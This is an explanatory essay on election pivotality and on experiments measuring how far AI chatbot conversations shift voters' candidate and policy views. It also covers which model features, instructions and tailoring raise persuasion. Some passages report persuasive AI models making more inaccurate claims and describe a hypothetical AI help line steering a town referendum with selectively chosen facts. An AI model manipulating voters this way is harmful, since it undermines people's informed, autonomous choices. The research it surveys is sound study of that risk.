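*What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) used state forecasts a week before the 2008 presidential election to estimate the chance that a single vote would decide it. The chance was about 1 in 60 million for the average American voter and about 1 in 10 million for voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado. Gelman (2016) repeated the exercise the day before the 2016 election, using a forecast by Pierre-Antoine Kremp. This time the chance was about 1 in a million in New Hampshire and Colorado, 1 in 2 million in Nevada, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and around 1 in a billion or less in the safest states.

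One might object that a single vote never decides a large election, because lawyers and officials take over when the count is close enough. In New Hampshire's 1974 Senate race, for example, Louis Wyman first led by 355 votes, then trailed John Durkin by 10 after a recount, and then led by 2 after another. According to Higham, a Senate panel spent weeks examining ballots before the state held a new election, which Durkin won by 27,000 votes.

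Gelman and Katz show that such disputes hardly change the odds that one vote decides an election. Suppose a court settles every margin under 500 votes, and a candidate's chance of winning there rises steadily from 0% when trailing by 500 to 100% when leading by 500. Switching one vote to that candidate moves the margin by two and raises the chance of winning by only a fifth of a percentage point. But the switch has this effect anywhere in the disputed range, whereas without disputes it would matter only near an exact tie. Adding up these small increases gives the same total probability, as long as the disputed range is much narrower than the uncertainty in the forecast.

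A commenter on Gelman's post raised a harder objection, that people willing to cheat would push results away from an exact tie. Gelman replied that a 1 in 1,000 chance of such interference would barely change his estimate. The objection matters even less for someone who converts thousands of voters, because that many votes could move the result all the way across the range where it would be disputed.

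### From one vote to a push

Converting $k$ voters changes the outcome with about $k$ times the probability of converting one. Since $k/n$ is the resulting shift in vote share, written $\delta$,

$$P(\text{the push flips the result}) \approx k \times \frac{f(\tfrac12)}{n} = \delta \times f(\tfrac12)$$

Doubling the number of voters in the town would halve the chance that any one vote decides the election, but the same percentage shift would convert twice as many people, so the shift would be just as likely to change the result.

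This approximation works for small shifts. For larger ones, the push changes the winner if the favoured side would otherwise have received between $50\% - \delta$ and 50%. If the forecast follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of that is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{50-\mu}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{50-\delta-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The results below are illustrative arithmetic, not published estimates, and their standard deviation of 4 points is an assumption. The shifts of 0.13 and 3.23 points are Kalla and Broockman's averages for late general-election contact and for ballot measures, and applying them in full assumes that the message reaches everyone.

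| Expected share without the push | Flipped by 0.13 points | Flipped by 2 points | Flipped by 3.23 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3% | 19% | 29% |
| 45% | 0.6% | 12% | 22% |
| 40% | 0.06% | 1.7% | 3.9% |

A side expected to lose by 45 to 55 needs 5 more points to draw level, so a 2-point push can help it win only if the forecast underestimated its support by at least 3 points. The side would win about 11% of contests with this forecast without the push, and about 23% with it.

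These results therefore depend heavily on the assumed forecast error. If the standard deviation were 2 points instead of 4, a 2-point push would flip 34% of the contests expected to be even, but only 6% of those where the candidate is expected to get 45%. Better forecasts would give an influencer more reason to target even contests over lopsided ones.

The historical margins of House races provide a check that doesn't depend on the bell curve. If a party contacted every voter in the country and had the average effect of late contact, its vote share would rise by 0.13 points, which would change the margin by 0.26 points. If close margins of different sizes are about equally common, as Mulligan and Hunter found, roughly 1.5 of the 435 House races would normally be within 0.26 points of a tie. The party would already be winning about half of these, so it could expect to gain less than one seat.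 A 2-point shift in vote share would gain about 11 seats.

The coin-flip model greatly overstates how easily an election can be steered. If a million voters each flipped a coin, the margin would normally be about 1,000 votes. Converting 1,000 voters would shift the margin by 2,000 and raise a side's chance of winning from 50% to about 98%. With a 4-point forecast error, the same conversions would raise it to only about 51%.

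### Choosing where to push before the count

The 2020 figure of 21,461 conversions is about one in 7,400 voters. To change the result with so few, an influencer would have had to know in advance that Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin would decide the election, and by what margins. Someone who knew the size of the shift needed, but not where it was needed, would have had to convert 0.31% of voters in every state to be sure of flipping those three. That is about 500,000 of the 158 million people who voted, or 23 times as many conversions.

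Forecasts can narrow down which states are likely to decide an election. Gelman's 2016 list had ten states in which a vote had at least a 1 in 5 million chance of being pivotal. Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and Michigan, the three that decided the election, were all on it. But none of them was at the top, and Hillary Clinton won New Mexico, which ranked level with Michigan, by about 8 points. Someone trying to swing the election by covering all ten states would have had to reach about two and a half times as many voters as someone who knew which three mattered. That would add to the cost, but a rich campaign could afford it.

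Forecasts are less useful for predicting how large a shift would change the result. A shift of 0.31 points would have produced a tie in 2020. The same shift would not have changed the winner in 2016, when Clinton needed about 0.38 points in Wisconsin. It also would not have flipped any of the three closest deciding states in 2024, when Kamala Harris needed about 0.85 points in Pennsylvania.

In smaller contests, it can be hard to predict even which ones will be close. The Republican who lost Minnesota's 1st District by 317 votes in 2026 had won it by nearly 17 percentage points two years earlier, as ABC News notes. Anyone choosing targets by the previous result would probably have left the district out. In New Hampshire's Senate race, by contrast, the margin grew from two votes to 27,000 with the same two candidates.

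Hindsight also makes particular groups look more important than they were. About 1.6 million people voted for Biden in Wisconsin, and his opponents could have won the state by converting any 10,342 of them. Nurses, veterans, suburban parents and people who drive red cars may each have included that many Biden voters, so someone could truthfully say that any of these groups decided the state. An influencer choosing whom to talk to needs to know which group will respond to the message, and the margin doesn't show that.

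### How districts concentrate the target

Voting by state or district can greatly reduce the number of conversions needed. Biden led the national vote in 2020 by about 7 million, so under a simple national count Trump would have needed about 3.5 million conversions instead of 21,461. Suppose the reservoir leads the town's referendum 520 to 480, but the result is decided by a majority of the town's five wards, each with 200 voters. The reservoir wins three wards, by 103–97, 115–85 and 120–80, and loses the other two by 91–109. Patching would win with four conversions in the closest ward, whereas it would need 21 in a town-wide count.

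This comparison also relies on hindsight, because it assumes that the influencer knows which ward is closest. Gelman and Katz compared the systems without hindsight. They took each presidential result from 1960 to 2000, added random errors at the national, regional, state and district levels to simulate other possible outcomes, and calculated how often one vote would have decided the election. Averaged over all voters, the chance was about the same under a national popular vote, the Electoral College and a system with one elector per congressional district. It varied far more from one election to the next than between systems. Gelman and Katz used the same voting patterns for all three systems, although campaigns and turnout would probably change under different rules.

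The Electoral College makes votes in some states worth far more than that average, which helps an influencer who can choose whom to contact. In 2008, converting a voter in New Mexico or Virginia was worth about six times as much as converting one chosen at random from the whole country. An influencer who talks to whoever calls gains nothing, on average, from the division of voters into districts.

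Districts can also make an overall result harder to change. In the 2026 House elections, converting 159 voters would have changed who represents Minnesota's 1st District, but no plausible number of votes in Minnesota alone could have changed which party controlled the House. Democrats won at least 260 of the 435 seats, so Republicans would have had to flip at least 43 of those seats to deny Democrats a majority.

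An influencer who cares about many separate votes has less need to predict which will be close. If thousands of towns used AI help lines like the one in the reservoir example, and these shifted the vote by 2 points in each of 1,000 evenly matched referendums, they would change about 190 of the results under the assumptions above, without anyone having to know beforehand which ones.

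## How far a conversation with an AI moves a voter

The help lines in the last example moved every referendum by 2 points. In experiments, one text conversation with an AI moves people's views on a policy by about 10 points on a 100-point scale when researchers ask immediately afterwards. The same kind of conversation moves Americans' choice of president by only 1 or 2 points, and roughly two-thirds of each effect disappears within a month. These figures come from online survey participants. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned voters to a persuasive AI and then counted real votes.

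### Three elections and a ballot measure

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested AI persuasion before national elections in the United States in 2024 and in Canada and Poland in 2025. Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates from 0 to 100, then exchanged text messages with a *large language model*, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model argued for one of the two candidates, chosen at random. Afterwards, participants rated their preference again and said whom they would vote for if the election were that day.

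The US experiment had 2,306 participants. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot, which was instructed to stay respectful and factual and to tailor its case to the person's stated political preferences. Another 1,530 people took part in Canada and 2,118 in Poland. Some chatbots in those two countries had extra restrictions, such as a ban on using facts, so the table gives the effects only for chatbots without such restrictions. Each effect is the difference, in points, between people who talked to opposing chatbots, followed by its 95% interval.

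| Election | Preference between the candidates | Stated vote for one candidate | Stated vote for the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | Harris: 3.06 (1.75 to 4.37) | Trump: 2.22 (1.01 to 3.42) |
| Canada | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | Carney: 8.43 (5.06 to 11.79) | Poilievre: 9.81 (6.74 to 12.87) |
| Poland, first round | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | Trzaskowski: 9.48 (4.54 to 14.41) | Nawrocki: 6.25 (2.21 to 10.30) |

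These comparisons are between people who heard opposite arguments, so they overstate what one chatbot achieves compared with no conversation. Talking to the pro-Harris chatbot instead of the pro-Trump one added 3.06 votes for Harris per 100 people and took 2.22 from Trump, which changes the margin by about 5.3 votes. If the two chatbots were equally effective, each accounts for half:

$$\frac{3.06 + 2.22}{2} \approx 2.6 \text{ net votes per 100 conversations}$$

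That is one conversion for about every 75 conversations. The same calculation gives 9.1 net votes per 100 conversations in Canada and 7.9 in Poland, or roughly one conversion for every 22 conversations in Canada and every 25 in Poland.

David Rand, one of the researchers who led the study, told Scientific American that the US effect was substantially bigger than one would expect from traditional video advertisements. The gap looks smaller when the effect is halved to give that of a single chatbot, which moved the preference rating by about 1.4 points. The 2020 presidential advertisements that Hewitt and colleagues analysed moved a similar rating by 0.8 points. The conversation was therefore less than twice as effective as a video, and it requires much more from the voter.

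A *Nature* referee for Rand's *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* worried that a committed partisan might move from 100 to 98, a meaningless change. Looking at stated votes mostly avoids this problem, because someone who makes that move still names the same candidate. Lin and colleagues decided to analyse the US votes only after seeing the data, but both US effects are large compared with their errors.

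The American chatbots also made their own candidate's supporters say they were more likely to vote, by about 2.5 points, without measurably discouraging the other candidate's supporters. More than half of the participants had already put their chance of voting at 100%, which left little room for an increase. The Canadian chatbots had no clear effect overall on how likely people said they were to vote.

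The largest shift by far was on a 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize and regulate psychedelic substances. Lin and colleagues recruited about 500 people in the state before the vote. Among the 193 without a strong view, those who heard the case for "yes" ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who heard the case for "no" (interval 17.0 to 28.5). Strong opponents who heard the case for "yes" became 14.8 points more supportive than opponents in a control group, while strong supporters who heard the case for "no" moved by only 5.6 points. The groups were small, but even a 17-point effect, the low end of the interval, would be far larger than any in the presidential race.

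### Why well-known candidates move people least

The effect on preferences in the United States was less than a third as large as in Canada or Poland. As the 2020 message tests suggested, the likeliest reason is how much Americans already knew about the candidates, Donald Trump in particular. A simple model treats an opinion as a weighted average of what a voter already knows and what the conversation adds:

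$$\text{shift} = \frac{m}{k+m} \times (\text{view the new arguments support} - \text{old view})$$

Here $k$ is the weight of what the voter already knows and $m$ is the weight of the conversation. Suppose a voter is at 20 on the scale and hears arguments that would justify 80 on their own. If existing knowledge counts four times as much as the conversation, the voter moves by 12 points. If it counts twenty times as much, the same arguments move the voter by about 3 points, even if the voter is neither stubborn nor irrational.

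Polarization makes the shift even smaller. People who have disliked a candidate for years know what their own side thinks of most arguments for that candidate, so they may give a new argument less weight. In the US experiment, a statistical model based mainly on people's earlier ratings accounted for 94% of the variation in their later ratings, compared with about 80% in Canada and Poland. The gap is partly because Americans' ratings were more spread out to begin with.

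Voters in Canada and Poland also had more to learn about one of the leading candidates, because he had never won an election before 2025. In Canada this was Mark Carney, a former central banker, and in Poland it was Karol Nawrocki, a historian.

However, these elections differed in more than familiarity. The experiments used different models and instructions, and both Canada and Poland have several sizable parties. The Polish results give a hint of how much the number of parties matters. Lin and colleagues also asked how people would vote in a runoff between the same two candidates, and the effects were larger, at 11.4 points for Rafał Trzaskowski and 13.3 for Nawrocki. Supporters of other candidates would have to choose again in a runoff, and some probably had no strong preference between the final two. The intervals overlap, so this is suggestive at best.

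The topic of conversation also mattered. In the US results, opposing chatbots moved people about 3.8 points apart when they discussed policies and about 1.9 points apart when they discussed the candidates' personalities. Voters are more likely to be unaware of a detail in a candidate's tax plan than to have no impression of the candidate's character.

Most policy questions are less familiar to voters than any presidential candidate. The Massachusetts conversations even moved participants' views on legalizing drugs in general, by 8.9 points, but had no clear effect on their views about cannabis, which the state's voters had legalized in 2016. This is weak evidence because the chatbot wasn't arguing about cannabis, but it is what we would expect if people had already made up their minds about it.

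### What makes an AI persuasive on an issue

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied political issues on a much larger scale, in three experiments with a combined sample of 76,977 that covered 19 models and 707 issues. Adults in the UK rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes to a model that argued for one side, and rated the statements again. Averaged across versions of the experiment, agreement rose by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

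There is no need to halve this figure, because the control group heard no argument. Measured the same way, one chatbot moved preferences by about 1.4 points in the US election, 5 in Canada and Poland, and 11 among people without strong views on psychedelics.

Reading a short AI-written message has about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. A 200-word message by GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, raised agreement by 6.1 points among people who read it, and a conversation with GPT-4o raised it by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6.

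Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in training computation was associated with 1.6 more points of persuasion. *Post-training*, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, can matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that apparently differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart in persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. They used more than 56,000 earlier conversations to build a *reward model*, which predicts how much each reply will change the listener's mind. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of freely available models, which had averaged 7.3. The smallest of these, Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a laptop, rose from about 6 to 9 points and matched a much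 larger version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the most successful past conversations added almost nothing.

The instructions given to a model also mattered. Telling it to provide facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Two methods that human persuaders use did worse than this basic instruction: reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and the patient questioning known as deep canvassing. Combining the best model, training, instructions and personalization produced an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who initially disagreed.

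Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared newer models with each other and with campaign advertisements. They recruited 19,145 Americans for two experiments about a $15 minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the first experiment, chatbots raised the share of people who supported the tuition policy by 20.3 points, while a video of up to a minute raised it by 13.5. Chatbots arguing against the higher minimum wage moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement in an earlier experiment.

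The video moved voters by 13.5 points, compared with 20.3 for the chatbots. Presidential advertisements moved voters by about one point in similar surveys, so the subject seems to matter far more than whether voters watch a video or talk to a chatbot.

In the second experiment, the chatbots argued against whatever the participant believed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect at 18.7 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 at 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 at 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 at 11.8. The order was the same on both issues. On the minimum wage, the gap between Claude and Grok was about three times its standard error, so it was almost certainly not due to chance.

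Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 now have more capable successors, as do GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, the strongest models in the 2025 study. Current models could well be more persuasive, but greater general ability doesn't guarantee it. The later version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, though both were probably much larger.

### Against expert human persuaders

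Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with expert human persuaders. Participants discussed one of ten UK policy positions by text, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the positions they expected to argue best and were paid for about eight hours of research. They also included 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each in their careers, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

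| Persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The last row compares the debaters only with the AI in the second experiment; by a similar comparison, the AI's lead before coaching was 6.0 points. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

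The AI's main advantage was speed. It replied with an average of 294 words in under a second, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short replies at a human pace, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). So the AI wasn't clearly better than a champion debater at choosing what to say in 50 words, but it could say much more in the same conversation. A telephone help line would probably lose some of this advantage, because speaking a reply takes longer than displaying it as text.

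Even the newest models in these experiments, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, now have successors. But if the advantage comes mainly from the volume of text, a more capable model may not add much to it, because reading speed limits how much text people can take in.

### Does the number of facts explain it?

Hackenburg and colleagues argue in both papers that AI persuades by making many fact-checkable claims, statements that someone could look up. In the 2025 study, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In the 2026 study, slowing the AI down cut its claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders.

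The election experiments support the view that facts help chatbots persuade. When Lin and colleagues told chatbots not to use facts, the difference in effect between opposing chatbots fell from 10.0 points to about 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make a model worse in other ways, such as by making its arguments stilted.

Their own results fit the theory less well. They gave the models the instruction that had worked best in 2025, which was to use information. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's average effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers were no more persuasive. Conversations in which the chatbot urged people to do something, such as call a representative, were much more persuasive, though a chatbot may be more likely to suggest this to someone who already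 seems convinced.

One result from the 2026 experiments with debaters also fits the theory poorly. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed-down AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI should have been much more persuasive. Information clearly helps, but a skilled person can apparently persuade as well with one good fact as an AI does with two or three.

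### True and false claims

Hackenburg and colleagues used a separate AI model, which they checked against professional fact-checkers, to assess 466,769 claims that persuasive AI models made in their 2025 conversations. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. Accuracy fell as the models became more persuasive. The later version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 78% of the time under other instructions but only 62% of the time when told to persuade with information. With the most persuasive combination of methods, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

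In all three countries Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing for the candidate on the right made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to stay factual. Vargiu and Nai suggest this reflects imbalances in the information the models contain.

The evidence suggests that the falsehoods aren't what persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make facts up, it made slightly more false claims and was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. After they adjusted for the total number of claims, conversations with more false ones weren't more persuasive. A model that has to produce many claims quickly probably makes more mistakes, and those mistakes persuade people about as well as true claims do.

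In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation ($r = 0.05$) with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up. An influencer could therefore lie without being noticed, but wouldn't need to. If the town's help line said only true things about the two reservoir projects, but chose the ones that favoured patching, it could be about as persuasive as one that lied. A rule against false statements would protect voters from being misinformed, but it wouldn't stop an AI from steering them.

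### How much lasts

Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect on Americans' candidate preference remained a month later. If the effect on votes faded at the same rate, 100 conversations a month before election day would gain about 0.9 net votes instead of 2.6. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on views about issues remained after a month.

The longest follow-up comes from the 2026 experiments. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked all of the about 4,000 participants in the attitude experiments the same questions again, and 2,782 answered, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

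These numbers suggest that most of the change fades quickly while a small part lasts a long time. At a constant rate of decay, with 40% of an effect surviving each month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, but about 14% was. However, the comparison mixes different experiments, issues and models.

These were policy questions that participants discussed for a study, mostly without anyone campaigning to change their minds back. In a real campaign, the effects of AI persuasion might disappear within a couple of months, as those of canvassing did in Ohio's 2016 Senate race.

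In the town, the effect would still be substantial after a month. Suppose the help line talks to 500 voters a month before the referendum and raises support for patching by 10 points, and 40% of that rise lasts. Twenty voters would still be converted on voting day, enough to turn the reservoir's lead of 520 to 480 into a tie. If the reservoir's supporters then raised the margin by 4 votes, as before, they would win by 502 to 498. This calculation assumes that a 10-point rise in average agreement adds ten votes per 100 people, which was roughly true of candidate ratings in the three elections but may not be true of issues.

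### From opinions to actions

The same researchers also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants talked about the charity Save the Children with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, when participants received another bonus, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on donations.

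The AI collected the donation before its persuasive effect had time to fade. In most elections, a campaign can't get people to vote that soon after persuading them. It could come close with voters who have a postal ballot at home, and a help line that answers questions about filling in the ballot would reach many of them when they are about to vote.

Changing opinions and prompting action may also take different skills. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, earlier work by several of the same researchers found that AI could get people to sign petitions and donate money, but that its effects on attitudes and behaviour could be uncorrelated. Conversations full of information, which change attitudes best, were less effective at prompting political action. This matters most for turnout, because someone who is going to vote anyway needs no push to act on a changed opinion.

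### Paid participants and no opponent

Participants in the election experiments knew that an AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). They might have been unusually open to persuasion, or might have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The 2026 experiments make the latter less convincing, because participants didn't know whether they were talking to an AI, some gave away real money, and part of the effect on attitudes lasted for months. But politeness could still explain some of the large drop in the effect between participants' first answers and their later ones.

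Trust in the AI probably also matters. In an exploratory analysis of the Canadian experiment, Lin and colleagues found that chatbots had a larger effect on people who generally trusted AI. Voters who came to see the town's help line as an advocate for patching might discount what it told them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive, so simply knowing that an AI wrote a message doesn't seem to be enough to make people discount it.

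Researchers also pay survey participants to keep reading, which a campaign usually can't do. As with advertisements, the effect on real votes is probably smaller than the effect on survey answers, but for AI conversations no one knows how much smaller.

The most important difference between the election experiments and a campaign may be that each participant heard from a chatbot on only one side. Two campaigns with equally persuasive AI would largely cancel each other out, as rival advertisers do. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the AI's developer would then have leverage over both campaigns, since it could decide which positions its models will argue for. The town's help line is in an even stronger position, because the reservoir's supporters have no help line of their own.

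### Looking for real votes

The study closest to a trial of real voting behaviour tested a chatbot that wasn't designed to persuade. In the weeks around the November 2024 election, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly gave California voters either BallotBot, a chatbot with access to the official voter guide, or an ordinary digital guide. BallotBot helped people answer detailed questions about the ballot measures, but it had no clear effect on their reported turnout or vote choices. A chatbot that selects facts to favour one side could have a different effect.

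The University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes a field experiment, planned for Brazil's October 2026 elections, that randomizes AI conversations on WhatsApp. The experiment is meant to reduce conspiracy beliefs and increase trust in elections, not to win votes for anyone.

Campaigns are already using AI chatbots without waiting for evidence that they work. Before Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, the Democratic-aligned group Defend Our Courts hired Convos, a company that texts voters to start AI conversations meant to win their support (Deseret News, 2026). Wisconsin Public Radio reported that the group used the chatbot to contact voters it had identified as undecided, in support of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Taylor won, but without a control group, we can't tell from her victory whether the chatbot helped.

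A proper test would be fairly easy to arrange. According to WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Convos aimed to work with more than 100 campaigns in 2026. Any of them could text only a random half of its list, then use public records to compare turnout between the two halves. Because the ballot is secret, measuring vote choice would require follow-up surveys or random assignment of whole precincts, as in the 2012 French canvassing experiment.

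## What tailoring messages to individuals adds

Experiments that compare tailored with untailored messages mostly find little difference. In the largest, Hackenburg and colleagues found that *personalization*, fitting a message to what the sender knows about the recipient, added about 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. Tailoring therefore may not explain much of the effect of Lin and colleagues' US chatbots, which tailored their arguments to each participant.

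Campaigns use the word "microtargeting" both for tailoring messages to individuals and for choosing whom to contact. These are separate decisions. A campaign can send the same leaflet to a chosen tenth of the voters, or send everyone a leaflet but vary the text.

### When tailoring can pay

Suppose the town's help line has two arguments for patching the old reservoir: patching costs less, and it avoids two years of roadworks. Half of the voters are retired and half commute to work. The arguments raise support by these amounts, in percentage points:

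| Voters | Cost argument | Roadworks argument |
|---|---|---|
| Retired | 6 | 2 |
| Commuters | 3 | 5 |

If the help line tells everyone about the cost, support rises by 4.5 points on average. If it tells retired voters about the cost and commuters about the roadworks, support rises by 5.5 points. In a town of 1,000, the extra point means ten more supporters.

In general, let $\tau(m,x)$ be the effect of message $m$ on people with recorded traits $x$. The gain from tailoring is

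$$E_x\!\left[\max_m \tau(m,x)\right] - \max_m E_x\!\left[\tau(m,x)\right]$$

which is the average effect when each group hears the message that works best for it, minus the effect of the best single message. The gain is zero if the same message is best for everyone, even if some people respond to it much more strongly than others. If commuters were half as responsive as retired voters to both arguments, the help line should call retired voters first, but it should tell everyone the same thing.

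The sender also needs data good enough to predict which message suits whom. If the help line mistook a third of each group for the other, the average effect would fall to 4.5 points, the same as without tailoring. If it guessed at random, the effect would be 4 points, worse than not tailoring.

### Matching advertisements by experiment

MIT News' *Study* describes survey experiments from 2022 in which Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues measured the gain from tailoring messages. They made video advertisements about two policies, an immigration bill called the U.S. Citizenship Act and a universal basic income. More than 23,000 people watched one randomly chosen video or saw only basic information about the policy. The researchers then used the results and a machine-learning model to predict which video would work best on people with particular traits.

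In a second phase, more than 5,000 new participants saw the video that had done best overall, a random video, a video the model picked for them, or only the basic information. Videos matched to viewers on a single trait could be 70% more effective than the best video for everyone. Matching on more traits, up to four, did no better.

The 70% is a relative gain, so if the best single video moved support by 1 point, the matched videos would move it by 1.7. The gain varied a lot between the two policies and was smaller in another experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign. Tailoring by experiment can clearly work, but a campaign probably shouldn't expect a 70% gain on a new issue.

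Using more traits may have added nothing because traits overlap, as party and ideology do. Small samples could be another reason. Four yes-or-no traits divide people into 16 groups, so a campaign testing ten videos on 11,500 people would have only about 70 viewers for each video in each group. A model can use data from similar groups, but there is still little evidence about any one combination of traits.

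David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that political campaigns also get much worse feedback than companies do. A company that advertises online can see who bought its product and keep improving its targeting, but a campaign can't see how anyone voted.

A similar test during the 2020 presidential election was less successful. In *Does Microtargeting Work?*, Jacobs-Harukawa (2021) trained a model to match survey respondents with one of five advertisements attacking Joe Biden. The matching had no significant effect on average, though it seemed to work in some groups. The average result is consistent with the 2016 experiments, which suggested that presidential advertisements work about equally well on everyone. If so, the model would have had few differences to exploit.

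### Asking an AI to guess

Pretesting takes thousands of participants. A language model could instead guess which argument would appeal to someone and write it on the spot. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested this with GPT-4 and 8,587 Americans. Participants first reported ten facts about themselves, including their age, religion, occupation and party. Most then read a 200-word message that GPT-4 wrote using one to nine of these facts. Others read a message based on no personal data, a message tailored to facts that weren't true of them, or no message. The table shows how many points each kind of message moved opinion, compared with no message.

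| Issue | Tailored | Not tailored | Tailored to false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average the tailored messages did slightly worse than the untailored ones, but the difference could easily be chance ($p = 0.226$). The interval for the gain from tailoring, calculated from that $p$-value, is about −3.6 to 0.8 points, so the experiment is fairly good evidence that this method doesn't add even one point. Giving GPT-4 more facts didn't clearly help either, and no single trait was more useful than the others.

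Participants noticed the tailoring a little, and were 4.3 points more likely to say that a correctly tailored message would appeal to someone somewhat like themselves. But a message can sound right for a person without changing their mind. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on an oversimplified picture of each group, which made some messages stereotyped or off-putting. Or perhaps the best arguments on these issues depend little on who hears them.

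Hackenburg and Margetts tested one model from 2023 with one set of instructions, and they suggest treating the result as a lower limit on what AI can do. When Teeny and Matz warned against reading too much into it, Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) and said they expected later experiments to find gains from tailoring.

### Personality and the choice of comparison

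Around 2016, the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica promoted tailoring political messages to people's personalities, which it inferred from their online behaviour. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, consider the firm's claims most likely exaggerated, but found some support for the approach. They studied *openness to experience*, a trait that describes how much someone seeks out the new and unfamiliar.

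In each of four studies, British participants rated ten political advertisements for persuasiveness on a five-point scale and answered a questionnaire about their openness. A separate model scored how well each advertisement suited open people. With real Facebook advertisements, each standard deviation of mismatch between person and advertisement lowered the rating by 0.07 or 0.08. With versions that AI models had rewritten for people high or low in openness, the drop was 0.03 for ChatGPT, while for the older GPT-3 it was 0.01 and indistinguishable from zero.

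Simchon and colleagues estimated by simulation that removing the typical mismatch would persuade another 2,490 people in every 100,000. The simulation counted people as persuaded if they rated the advertisement above the midpoint of the scale, so the figure is not a count of votes. None of the four studies measured whether anyone's opinion had changed. Advertisement ratings correlate with attitudes and intentions at about 0.41, so they are only a rough guide to who changes their mind.

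Another difficulty is that the studies compare matched advertisements with mismatched ones, whereas a campaign that doesn't tailor its messages would send everyone its best general message. The choice of comparison can reverse the result. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, correctly tailored messages were 55% more persuasive than those tailored to false information, but 22% less persuasive than untailored ones.

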